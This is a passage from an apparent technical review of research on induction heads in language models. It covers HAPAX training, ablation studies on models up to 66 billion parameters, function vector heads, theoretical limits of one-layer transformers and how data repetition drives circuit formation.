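Neither average is a neutral comparison, however. Learning to avoid repetition hurts a model when the right answer has already appeared and helps it when every answer in the examples is wrong. The effect is obvious in a larger HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters, which classified sentiment correctly 28.8% of the time in the standard test and 86.7% of the time when the right answer was left out of the examples. Seeing no examples of the right answer should make a task harder, so much of this gain must come from avoiding the answers already shown.

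The fairest comparison is therefore on word forms, meanings and translation, where the right answer almost never appears in the examples and the two tests give nearly the same results. The HAPAX model did better on both types, although neither model could translate much. These results are good evidence that a model can learn such tasks without strong induction heads, but they don't establish that suppressing induction improves few-shot learning in general.

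The timing supports this too. In two further pairs of runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference had peaked by step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens. With the answers kept out, few-shot accuracy in both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose. So even in ordinary training, this sort of few-shot learning began well after the phase change. Yin and Steinhardt saw few-shot accuracy start to rise earlier, but on a different test.

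### How far to trust the HAPAX result

Leaving nearly a third of the tokens out of the loss could harm a model no matter which tokens they are. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens left out, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random strings with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX's low accuracy on this task was therefore due to which tokens were left out. The researchers stopped this control at step 5,000, so we don't know how random masking would have affected few-shot accuracy later in training.

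The main results come from one random seed. The two further pairs of runs used different seeds, hardware and numerical precision and gave similar results, with one or two strong prefix-matching heads in the HAPAX models and eight or nine in the ordinary ones. Results were also similar for the larger models. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% in the standard test, against 23.0% for the ordinary model, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answers kept out. But all these accuracies are low, and harder few-shot tasks that only stronger models can do might depend on induction in a way that these tasks don't.

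HAPAX also weakened induction without eliminating it. The model copied much worse at step 5,000 than at the end of training, so it evidently recovered some of the ability. Some heads may be biased towards prefix matching from the start. When the researchers gave an untrained model the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head, the highest prefix-matching score in the later layers, which were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

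A stricter version of HAPAX also excluded pairs of *similar* tokens, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. This model could hardly copy at all and was also worse at the 34 tasks, scoring 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answers kept out. Perhaps few-shot learning needs some looser form of matching, but Şahin and colleagues suspect that the model simply lost too much useful training. A control that ignored 52.5% of the tokens at random could help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

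Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to neighbouring positions instead. When they reset any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn to copy as long as copying helps them predict the training text. The penalised model is a real example of the awkward case for the existence claim, since it copied well without heads that pass the standard test.

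### What the token-loss difference measures

In the two further runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference settled at about 0.42 nats, very close to what Olsson and colleagues found in their models. In the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and then became negative, so they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. These models could still learn from examples in the prompt.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only texts where copying couldn't predict either of the two tokens. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the HAPAX model did about as well. The jump that Olsson and colleagues used to define the phase change was therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

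A simple model shows why. Suppose a share $c_t$ of the tokens at position $t$ completes a pair that has already occurred. Let the average loss be $r$ on those tokens and $u$ on all others, at both positions. Then

$$L_{50} - L_{500} = (c_{500} - c_{50})\,(u - r)$$

More of the text repeats by token 500, so $c_{500}$ is larger than $c_{50}$. Once a model learns to copy, $r$ drops and the difference jumps, even if the model gets no better at using context in other ways. The first factor depends only on the text, which may partly explain why models of very different sizes all end up near 0.4 nats. It can't fully explain it, because $u$ falls as models get larger, and $r$ would have to fall by the same amount to keep the difference constant.

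This supports the loss claim by tying the token-loss difference to copying in models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, far larger than the small models in which Olsson and colleagues removed heads. It does not show how much of the copying induction heads do, because a model can copy in other ways. Measuring that requires removing the heads from an ordinary model.

The few-shot claim loses much of its support. The case for it relied on the token-loss difference tracking in-context learning in general, so that whatever explains the jump also explains most few-shot learning. If the jump is mostly copying, that no longer follows. HAPAX also shows that few-shot learning can develop without the jump and with hardly any strong induction heads.

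But a model that can manage without induction heads is different from one that has them and doesn't use them. The HAPAX model may have learned another method because training no longer rewarded copying. Some sign of this is that removing the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as the researchers removed more of them. Function vector heads formed in both models and mattered for few-shot learning.

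HAPAX also still rewards the looser matching that the few-shot claim depends on. In the capitals prompt, a head that links Egypt with Greece has to help produce *Cairo*, which has not appeared before, so predicting it counts fully towards the loss. Heads that match similar words could therefore do much of the few-shot learning in both models. But in the HAPAX model, most of these heads would fail the random-token test, so they would not be induction heads by the 2022 definition.

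## Removing the heads from trained models

HAPAX does not show how much ordinary models depend on their induction heads. The direct test is to ablate the heads in an ordinary trained model, which researchers have done in models of up to 20 billion parameters. Their results seem to contradict each other, partly because ablations are easy to misread.

### What an ablation measures

Researchers can remove a head by replacing its output with zero or with its average, and the choice affects what they remove. Part of what a head adds to the residual stream may be nearly the same for every text. Replacing the output with zero removes this constant part as well as the part that depends on the text. Using the average keeps the constant part, but the result then depends on which texts are averaged. If they are all few-shot prompts, anything the head does equally in every few-shot prompt remains.

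A head can influence later heads by changing where they attend or what they pass on. Olsson and colleagues separated these effects with a "pattern-preserving" ablation. They ran the model once and recorded all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads held to their recorded patterns. In a model without MLPs, this subtracts from the logits the contribution of every path that goes through the head. This method suits the induction heads in small attention-only models, which sit in the last layer and write directly to the logits. But it would greatly understate the usefulness of a previous-token head, because that head contributes to induction by changing the induction head's attention pattern.

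Heads can also be redundant. Suppose a model would give the correct token a probability of 2% without two particular heads, and each head raises the token's logit by 4. The loss is 0.02 nats with both heads (a probability of 98%), 0.64 with one, and 3.91 with neither. Removing either head alone therefore raises the loss by about 0.6 nats, while removing both raises it by 3.9. Adding up the effects of ablating each head separately would miss about two thirds of the pair's combined effect.

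Ablating a head removes everything it does. If the head performs induction and also has another function, the damage alone can't show which of the two mattered.

### The small models of 2022

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one head at a time at many points in training. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For the two-layer model, they could also argue against the only other plausible source, ordinary copying heads, because one-layer models have those too and still show little token-loss difference.

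Removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text can compensate for more of the damage at token 500 than at token 50, because there is more of it. A change in this measure after an ablation therefore does not always reflect a change in the model's ability to use context.

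In small models with MLPs, the evidence for the loss claim is weaker because an MLP layer may process the information a head has moved. Removing the head then removes their joint effect, without showing how much of it was due to the head.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its full-scale models because they would have taken too much compute. The paper estimates that the compute for a full set of ablations grows as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, since the compute for each run is proportional to $N$ and the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$. A model a thousand times larger would then need about 10,000 times as much compute. The real figure is higher, because the largest model has 50 times as many heads as the smallest full-scale one, not ten times. This explains why the paper doesn't ablate every head at every checkpoint. But removing the highest-scoring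 induction heads from one fully trained model would have taken only a few extra runs, and it would have tested the claim about loss where it was weakest.

### A 66-billion-parameter model with most of its heads removed

The largest model in this literature is OPT-66B, which has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 in total. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, wanted to know how many of these heads the model needs for 14 standard language tasks, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Testing each head separately would have taken too long, so they estimated its importance from gradients:

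$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\, o_h^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_h} \right|$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly with the output.

The researchers then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. But accuracy fell when they removed more than about 20% of the MLP layers, or 10% if the prompt contained examples.

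A small set of heads scored high on both prefix matching and copying, and this set overlapped with the important heads. Heads that mattered for prompts with examples also generally had higher prefix-matching scores than heads that mattered for prompts without examples. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that induction heads do more than literal copying.

But this is a correlation between two scores. The researchers never removed the induction heads specifically, so nobody knows what OPT-66B would have lost without them. The model's total prefix-matching score also began to fall steeply once they had removed about 40% of the heads, well before accuracy did, so the model could apparently lose a fair amount of prefix matching without much harm to these tasks.

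### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In Llama, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over ordinary English text. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, which rules out the importance of those layers as the explanation for any difference.

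The first tasks used invented patterns so that the model had to rely on the prompt. In one, the model labels a string of four letters "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt; guessing would score 50%.

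| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The paper's headline figure of about 32% comes from the drop of 31.6 percentage points in the first row. Removing 3% of the heads lowers Llama's score by up to 39.8 points. The larger model's score drops less in these rows, but that model comes from a different family, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

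Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In most settings, this did nearly as much damage to Llama as removing the heads, which is good evidence that the heads matter because of this attention pattern and not something else they do. In InternLM2, it often did more damage than removal. One possible reason is that a blocked head must still attend to other tokens, so it may pass on misleading information, whereas removing a head leaves a harmless average in its place.

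On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest prefix-matching scores wiped out 64% of this benefit, compared with 12% for random heads. For classifying film reviews by sentiment, it wiped out 113%, so the model did worse with examples than it had without them. For hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

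Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, removed all the induction heads from three Qwen2.5 models. They tested the models on strings of random tokens with a hidden structure. For example, a string could consist of the chunks *abc*, *bca* and *cba* repeated in random order. Because *c* is followed by *a* in *bca* but by *b* in *cba*, the model has to identify which chunk it is in before it can copy the right continuation.

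Without induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than it had with them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The largest model may have another way to do the task, or it may have heads that help with copying but score below the cut-off for induction heads. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The right answer always repeats something earlier in the string, so the experiment shows that the models use these heads to copy, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where the answer is new.

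In the same study, Saanum and colleagues removed a head that attends to the previous token from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still found the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, which it should not have done if it depended on the removed head as in the two-layer circuit. However, it almost completely lost the ability to pick the token from the right kind of chunk. Other heads presumably supply the identity of the previous token, while the removed head carries information about a longer stretch of text.

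### Function vector heads

None of these studies checked whether the heads they removed also had another function. Yin and Steinhardt checked whether such heads also carried a function vector, a compact encoding of a task that separate groups led by Todd and Hendel had described shortly before. They tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

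To find function vector heads, they start with proper few-shot prompts for a task $t$, such as naming capitals, and average a head's output over them. Call this average $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples to get a prompt $\tilde p$, such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", which no longer shows the task properly. The head's score is the amount by which inserting its average output raises the model's output for the right answer $y$, here *Cairo*:

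$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A high score means that the head's output carries information about the task, because the average contains nothing specific to Egypt. In most of the models, inserting the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads into a shuffled prompt restored most of the accuracy that the model had with correct examples.

The best function vector heads and the best induction heads are mostly different. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of each and found no overlap in seven of the twelve models and 5–15% in the others. But the scores are correlated, and a typical top head of one type ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. A head in the top tenth for induction may still do hardly any induction. In Llama-3-8B, for instance, only about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score above 0.3.

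Yin and Steinhardt tested the ablations on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads. Removing the highest-scoring function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing the highest-scoring induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than removing random heads. To avoid removing heads that ranked highly as both types, they then repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

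This changed the result for induction heads. In models with over 1 billion parameters, removing them now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it badly. The two types had similar effects in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and the gap widened with model size. Induction scores were about as high in large models as in small ones, so the large models still had induction heads, but these heads were no longer important for this kind of few-shot task.

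The pattern reversed for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did. This supports the loss claim over its main rival, but the effect of the induction heads became less distinct as the models grew, and they could matter more than function vector heads without producing more than half of the difference. In models below 160 million parameters, neither type had much more effect than random heads. That fits poorly with the strong effect that Olsson and colleagues found in models of similar depth, though their clearest cases were models without MLPs and they removed heads by a different method.

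The comparison also isn't quite even. Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their contribution to few-shot tasks, and induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They used separate tasks for choosing and testing, which avoids the most obvious circularity, but one would still expect heads chosen for few-shot performance to matter more for it. The function vector score also doesn't show how a head arrives at its encoding of the task, which might involve some loose form of matching between the examples.

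### Why the studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt offer three reasons why earlier work gave induction heads a bigger role: it used a different measure, ignored the overlap between the two types of heads, and sometimes relied on small models. They consider the measure most important.

The choice of measure explains most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. In a direct test, the same ablations in the same models gave opposite results for few-shot accuracy and for the token-loss difference. Model size also explains part of the conflict, since induction heads did matter for few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

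Neither reason explains Crosbie and Shutova's results. They measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt tested. If induction heads matter less for few-shot learning as models grow, the drops in accuracy should have been small.

The remaining possible explanation is overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. In the seven models where the top 2% of each type had no heads in common, sparing the function vector heads makes no difference until more than 2% of the heads are removed. In the other models, it would spare at most one or two of every ten. Crosbie and Shutova removed about ten heads from Llama-3-8B, and accuracy on the letter task fell almost to chance. For overlap to explain this, one or two heads would have to cause most of the drop, or Llama-3-8B would have to combine the two functions in the same heads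 far more often than the models that Yin and Steinhardt examined. Ruling this out would require measuring function vector scores in Llama-3-8B, but overlap doesn't seem the most likely explanation.

The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the answer is always one of a few labels that already appear in the prompt, and in the pattern tasks those labels have no meaning. The model has to find an example like the current one and copy its label, which is what an induction head with loose matching would do. Yin and Steinhardt average over 19 tasks, many of which require the model to know the answer, and this average can hide a few tasks where induction heads matter a great deal. HAPAX also supports this explanation, because suppressing induction severely reduced performance when the answer was in the prompt but not when the model had to produce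 something new.

If this is right, both groups' results can be correct, and the few-shot claim is too broad. Induction heads are important for few-shot tasks that amount to finding and copying a label. The evidence is against the claim that they account for most few-shot performance on the wider mixture of tasks in models above 1 billion parameters.

### Do induction heads turn into function vector heads?

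The training history of the Pythia models suggests a link between the two types. Function vector heads appear at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, compared with step 1,000 for induction heads. Many of the heads that become strong function vector heads begin as induction heads. Their induction scores rise with those of other induction heads, then fall as their function vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

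They conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this view, a model first learns the simple mechanism, which helps it learn the more effective one, and then relies on the simple one less. This fits the order in which the heads form and the tendency of function vector heads to sit in slightly deeper layers. It would also explain why few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads form but keeps improving long afterwards.

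Yin and Steinhardt also consider the alternative that these heads perform both functions rather than changing from one to the other. The heads' induction scores would then decline only because their attention is divided between more tasks. The main objection is that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage, which would be unexpected if performing both functions were essential.

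Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so the intermediate stage in the conjecture can't be necessary for every head. The observation that heads changed from induction to function vectors, but not the reverse, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because function vector heads appear so late in training that few heads had time to make the reverse change. Heads also stop doing induction for other reasons. Xu found that early induction heads in Pythia 1B became attention sinks.

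Yin and Steinhardt left the obvious test, removing induction heads during training, to future work. HAPAX comes close to that test. Function vector heads formed there even though hardly any strong induction heads did. Strong literal induction heads are therefore not a necessary precursor to function vector heads, although weaker heads or heads with looser matching could still have been one. In ordinary training, function vector heads may develop from strong induction heads simply because those are available.

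### The MLP layers matter too

All these experiments compare heads with other heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) also removed MLP layers in *Reading Without a Reader*, a study mainly about how models represent the text they read and write. The study removed the single best induction head from each of eight small open models in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and measured the effect on a synthetic copying task, with 24 random heads as a comparison.

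Removing the induction head hurt copying far more than removing a typical random head in OPT-125M and Pythia 160M, and somewhat more in Pythia 410M. In the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance, even though their best heads easily passed the attention test. Other heads may have compensated for the removed one. In Pythia 160M, removing the head did not weaken the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings, so the removal did not damage every ability.

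But removing the MLP layer next to the head hurt copying about as much or more. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction heads play a causal role in copying, not that attention matters more than MLPs.

This result doesn't show that the MLP layer is part of the induction circuit. An MLP layer in Pythia 70M has about 16 times as many parameters as one head, and removing that many from a six-layer model would probably disrupt almost any task. A fairer comparison would remove other MLP layers and check whether copying suffers less. Still, the result is a reason for caution in applying the two-layer circuit, which had no MLPs, to models that have them. OPT-66B also tolerated losing a much larger share of its heads than of its MLP layers.

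### Heads that copy meanings

The few-shot claim depends on looser matching, by meaning. Heads that specialise in this might score poorly on random tokens, which have no meaning to match.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that link related words. If a text mentions that a pen is for writing, such a head attends to *pen* and makes *writing* more likely. The researchers added up the boosts a head gave to earlier words in the text and scored the head by the related word's share of that total. In InternLM2-1.8B, the best heads scored close to 0.3 for linking verbs with their subjects or objects, and less than 0.1 when the researchers substituted an arbitrary word. Relations such as "part of" or "used for" each involved 5 to 15 heads.

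"Semantic induction head" is a loose use of the term "induction head". The related word doesn't have to follow the word that the head attends to, and the head doesn't have to find an earlier copy of the current token. A head could therefore qualify as one without doing anything like [A][B] … [A] → [B].

The researchers also trained a model of about 1 billion parameters and followed it through training. Its use of earlier text, measured by loss, improved from the start. After about 1.6 billion tokens, it began to copy the format of the examples in a prompt, giving a number when the example answers were numbers. It began to get the answers right only after about 4 billion tokens. Some of the heads that link related words developed around then, while the copying scores of some other heads began to fall. Ren and colleagues suggest that direct copying can interfere when a task requires more than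 repeating a label.

They infer that the semantic heads are crucial to few-shot learning, but their only evidence is timing. Four billion tokens also falls within the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw ordinary induction heads form, so many other changes could explain the improvement equally well. The study doesn't report removing the heads.

When Bau Lab removed the token-copying heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Translating single words depended instead on heads that copy meanings, which the lab calls "concept induction heads". An ablation that selects heads by their attention on random tokens could therefore leave many of these concept heads in place. The model could then still perform few-shot tasks that depend on meaning, even if it solves them by a looser kind of induction.

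## Why the heads form, and when: theory and a fitted law

Ablations show what induction heads do in a trained model, but not why models of such different sizes form the same heads, or why the heads appear early and suddenly in training. If the heads form because of something in the task or the text, which large and small models share, we have reason to expect them in large models too, but not if they form because of some peculiarity of small models.

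### What induction costs in one layer

The informal argument about one-layer models covered only a single head. Sanford and colleagues proved a limit for any number of heads. In their version of the task, the model reads $n$ tokens and has to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision per number always gets this right, then

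$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and wants to know bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice may send Bob one message, but she doesn't know which bit he wants. She therefore has to send at least $k$ bits, because with a shorter message two different strings would look the same to Bob. Now let them build an input for the transformer together:

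$$e_1\; f_1\; e_2\; f_2\; \dots\; e_k\; f_k\; ?$$

Bob chooses the $e$ tokens. He puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 everywhere else. The input ends with a question mark, so the correct output is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is Bob's bit.

A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens. In a one-layer model, what each token adds to this average depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her tokens and send Bob the result, which takes about $hmp$ bits for all the heads. Bob adds the contributions of his tokens and computes the answer. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work, $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, which is about half of $n$.

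With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only needs to grow with $\log n$. This is why Sanford and colleagues call the one-layer model exponentially larger. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit version of the two-layer circuit with one head per layer, in which the current, previous and copied tokens each have their own section of the vector.

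The proof also explains why smeared keys made induction possible in one layer. A smeared key mixes one of Alice's tokens with one of Bob's, so neither can compute their share alone. The method does not extend to deeper models. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that no comparably short exchange of messages could reproduce every two-layer transformer.

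The theorem constrains real models only weakly. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads with 64 dimensions each. At 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is 12,288, six times the 2,048 tokens that the models could read, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction in a model of that size. The theorem also requires a correct answer on every possible input, while a language model would benefit from being right most of the time. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this kind never prove that a given number of heads is too few at every width and precision.

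So the proof can't fully explain why real one-layer models lack induction heads. Part of the reason is probably that training doesn't find the large solution that a single layer requires. Edelman and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a task that requires induction, and it never made the sudden improvement that two-layer models did. The theory does establish that a small solution exists for any model with at least two layers, however large the model is, but not that training will find it.

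### Parts that pay off only together

Training changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change would lower the loss. This makes a circuit with several parts slow to start, because improving one part hardly lowers the loss while the others are missing.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with three vectors whose product has to match a target. Single numbers show the same effect. Let the loss be

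$$L = \tfrac12 (1 - abc)^2$$

and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1. The pressure on $a$ to grow is $(1-abc)\,bc$, or about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ were already 1, it would be 0.9, which is 90 times as strong. When all three learn together, the loss falls by less than a quarter in the first 8.1 units of time and then by another 69 percentage points in the next 1.4. With $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, there is no plateau, and the loss falls fastest at the very beginning.

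Singh and colleagues then looked for the corresponding parts in a small but real transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two images of written characters with arbitrary labels, followed by a third image that the model had to give one of those labels. For a long time the model was right on half the prompts, because it had learned only to guess between the two labels. Then its accuracy rose quickly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

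The researchers repeated the training with parts of the computation "clamped", or held in their finished form from the start. If the remaining parts still produced a plateau and a sudden drop, at least two of them had to depend on each other to form.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
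| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Mostly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

These experiments suggest three interacting parts: a previous-token head, a match between the current token and the stored one, and a copying step. The copying step was unexpected because earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. The experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints because they changed what the model had to learn and showed how this affected when the heads formed.

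Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found a similar sequence in another two-layer model. Each prompt contained eight of 32 possible labels. The model first learned to pick one of those eight at random. Later, its accuracy jumped, and at the same moment both layers developed the attention patterns of an induction circuit. A simplified model that couldn't learn to favour labels over other tokens still made the jump, so learning to favour labels is not a necessary first step.

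A partial solution can delay the learning of induction. Edelman and colleagues generated each training text from its own random rules about which token tends to follow which, using only two or three different tokens. Their models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted whichever tokens had been common in the text so far, and finally switched, quite suddenly, to predicting what had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When the researchers chose rules that made all tokens equally common, so that the second strategy was useless, the models learned induction much faster. Ordinary language allows many such partial solutions, including the skip-trigrams of one-layer models.

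But a sudden jump doesn't prove that a two-layer circuit is forming. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) reports a plateau and then a sharp drop in loss with only a single attention layer followed by one matrix. The task was to find the one relevant token among $T$ and transform it correctly. At first the layer spreads its attention evenly, so the matrix receives only a weak signal from the relevant token and learns slowly. Until the matrix has learned something, attending to the right token doesn't help. Once both have made some progress, each speeds up the other. Any ability that requires picking out a few tokens could appear in this way. An abrupt phase change in a large model is therefore consistent with induction heads but doesn't show that they caused it.

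### One toy model, stage by stage

Muşat and colleagues worked out the order in which the parts form. Their model reads $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again, whose label it has to give. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output matrix. Under the researchers' assumptions, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the matrices are. In their experiments, just three of these ended up large:

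- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, in the first layer.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has stored a matching item, in the second layer.
- $\gamma$ passes the attended label on to the output.

These are the same three parts that Singh and colleagues found. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the model learned in nearly the same way and slightly faster.

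With ten pairs, the model reads 21 tokens. At the start $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero, and both layers spread their attention evenly.

*Copying comes first.* The second layer returns an average of all 21 tokens. The right label makes up only 1/21 of it, but outputting the average is still better than outputting nothing, so $\gamma$ grows. With more pairs, the right label is a smaller part of the average, so $\gamma$ grows more slowly. The time needed is proportional to $N$.

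*Matching comes second.* The first layer has learned nothing yet, but its even average already contains some information about which label goes with which item. At the third label, the average covers six tokens, so the third item makes up a sixth of it. At the tenth label, it covers 20 tokens, and the third item makes up only a twentieth. Each item therefore leaves its strongest trace on its own label, and $\beta$ can begin to use this trace. The signal is very faint because the trace and the attention are both weak, and the time needed grows with $N^2$.

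*The previous-token head comes last.* By then the model can match and copy, so any extra attention from a label to its own item immediately improves the answer. As a result, $\alpha$ grows quickly and the loss drops sharply.

Muşat and colleagues proved this order and these rates, counting each part as present once its value passes one half. Doubling the number of pairs should make the circuit take about four times as long to form. Zucchet and colleagues measured a similar rate in transformers with MLPs on a similar task. The time grew with the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, so doubling the pairs multiplies it by about 4.8.

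An engineer would find this order odd, because the circuit's first step forms last. Edelman and colleagues also found that the second layer learns first in their simplified model, though they considered the evidence in actual transformers less clear.

Several of the theory's assumptions fail for language models. The toy model's weights all start at zero, whereas a language model's start at random values. Each update uses the exact average over all possible prompts, so there is no sampling noise. The theorem about timing assumes that all items and labels are at right angles to each other, which rules out related meanings. It also assumes that the final item always comes from the last pair. The toy model learns only from its answer to the final item, while a language model learns from its prediction at every position. The toy model also has no MLPs and nothing else useful to learn.

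Large models also have many heads that could take on each part. If hundreds of circuits formed independently, they might start at different times and make the jump more gradual. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, each of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task alone, but all eight together learned it sooner. A large model, with more heads available, might therefore form the circuit earlier than a small one. These theories describe the smallest network that can do the task, so they don't settle either question. They give a good reason to expect a sudden change at any size, since a large model needs the same three parts, but they don't predict when it will happen.

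### Repetition in the text creates the demand

Training will assemble the parts only if the finished circuit lowers the loss, and this depends on the text. A 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, as Reddy describes it, tested which features of the data matter, using a 12-layer transformer and labelled images. The model could either memorise which label belonged to which class of image or read the label from examples in the prompt. Reddy reproduced the main results with two attention layers:

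- Clustering several examples of the same class in one prompt favoured reading from the prompt.
- Having many classes favoured it too, because there was more to memorise.
- When a few classes were very common and many were rare, as with words in a language, the model learned to do both.

Names in a novel meet all these conditions. There are too many to memorise, most are rare, and each one clusters in a few texts. A larger model can store more names, but it still needs to copy them from the text because it can't determine from storage which names an unseen story will use. The amount of repetition in a text depends on the text and the tokeniser, not on the model's size. This continuing need to copy is the best reason to expect induction heads in large models. HAPAX supports this, since few strong induction heads formed when training didn't reward copying.

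Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition is enough for the heads to form. They describe a text by two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of its tokens that have already occurred in the same context. *Reliability* is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In *oak fig seven rope tin lamp oak fig tin lamp*, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, *oak* and *tin*, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

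The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, even when 90% of tokens were repeats. With a frequency of 0.1, they formed as long as the reliability was at least 0.3. The boundary between success and failure roughly follows

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

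where $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ the reliability at which the best head should reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5. Near the boundary, other features of the text made a difference. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when word frequencies resembled those of natural language and the words fell into categories.

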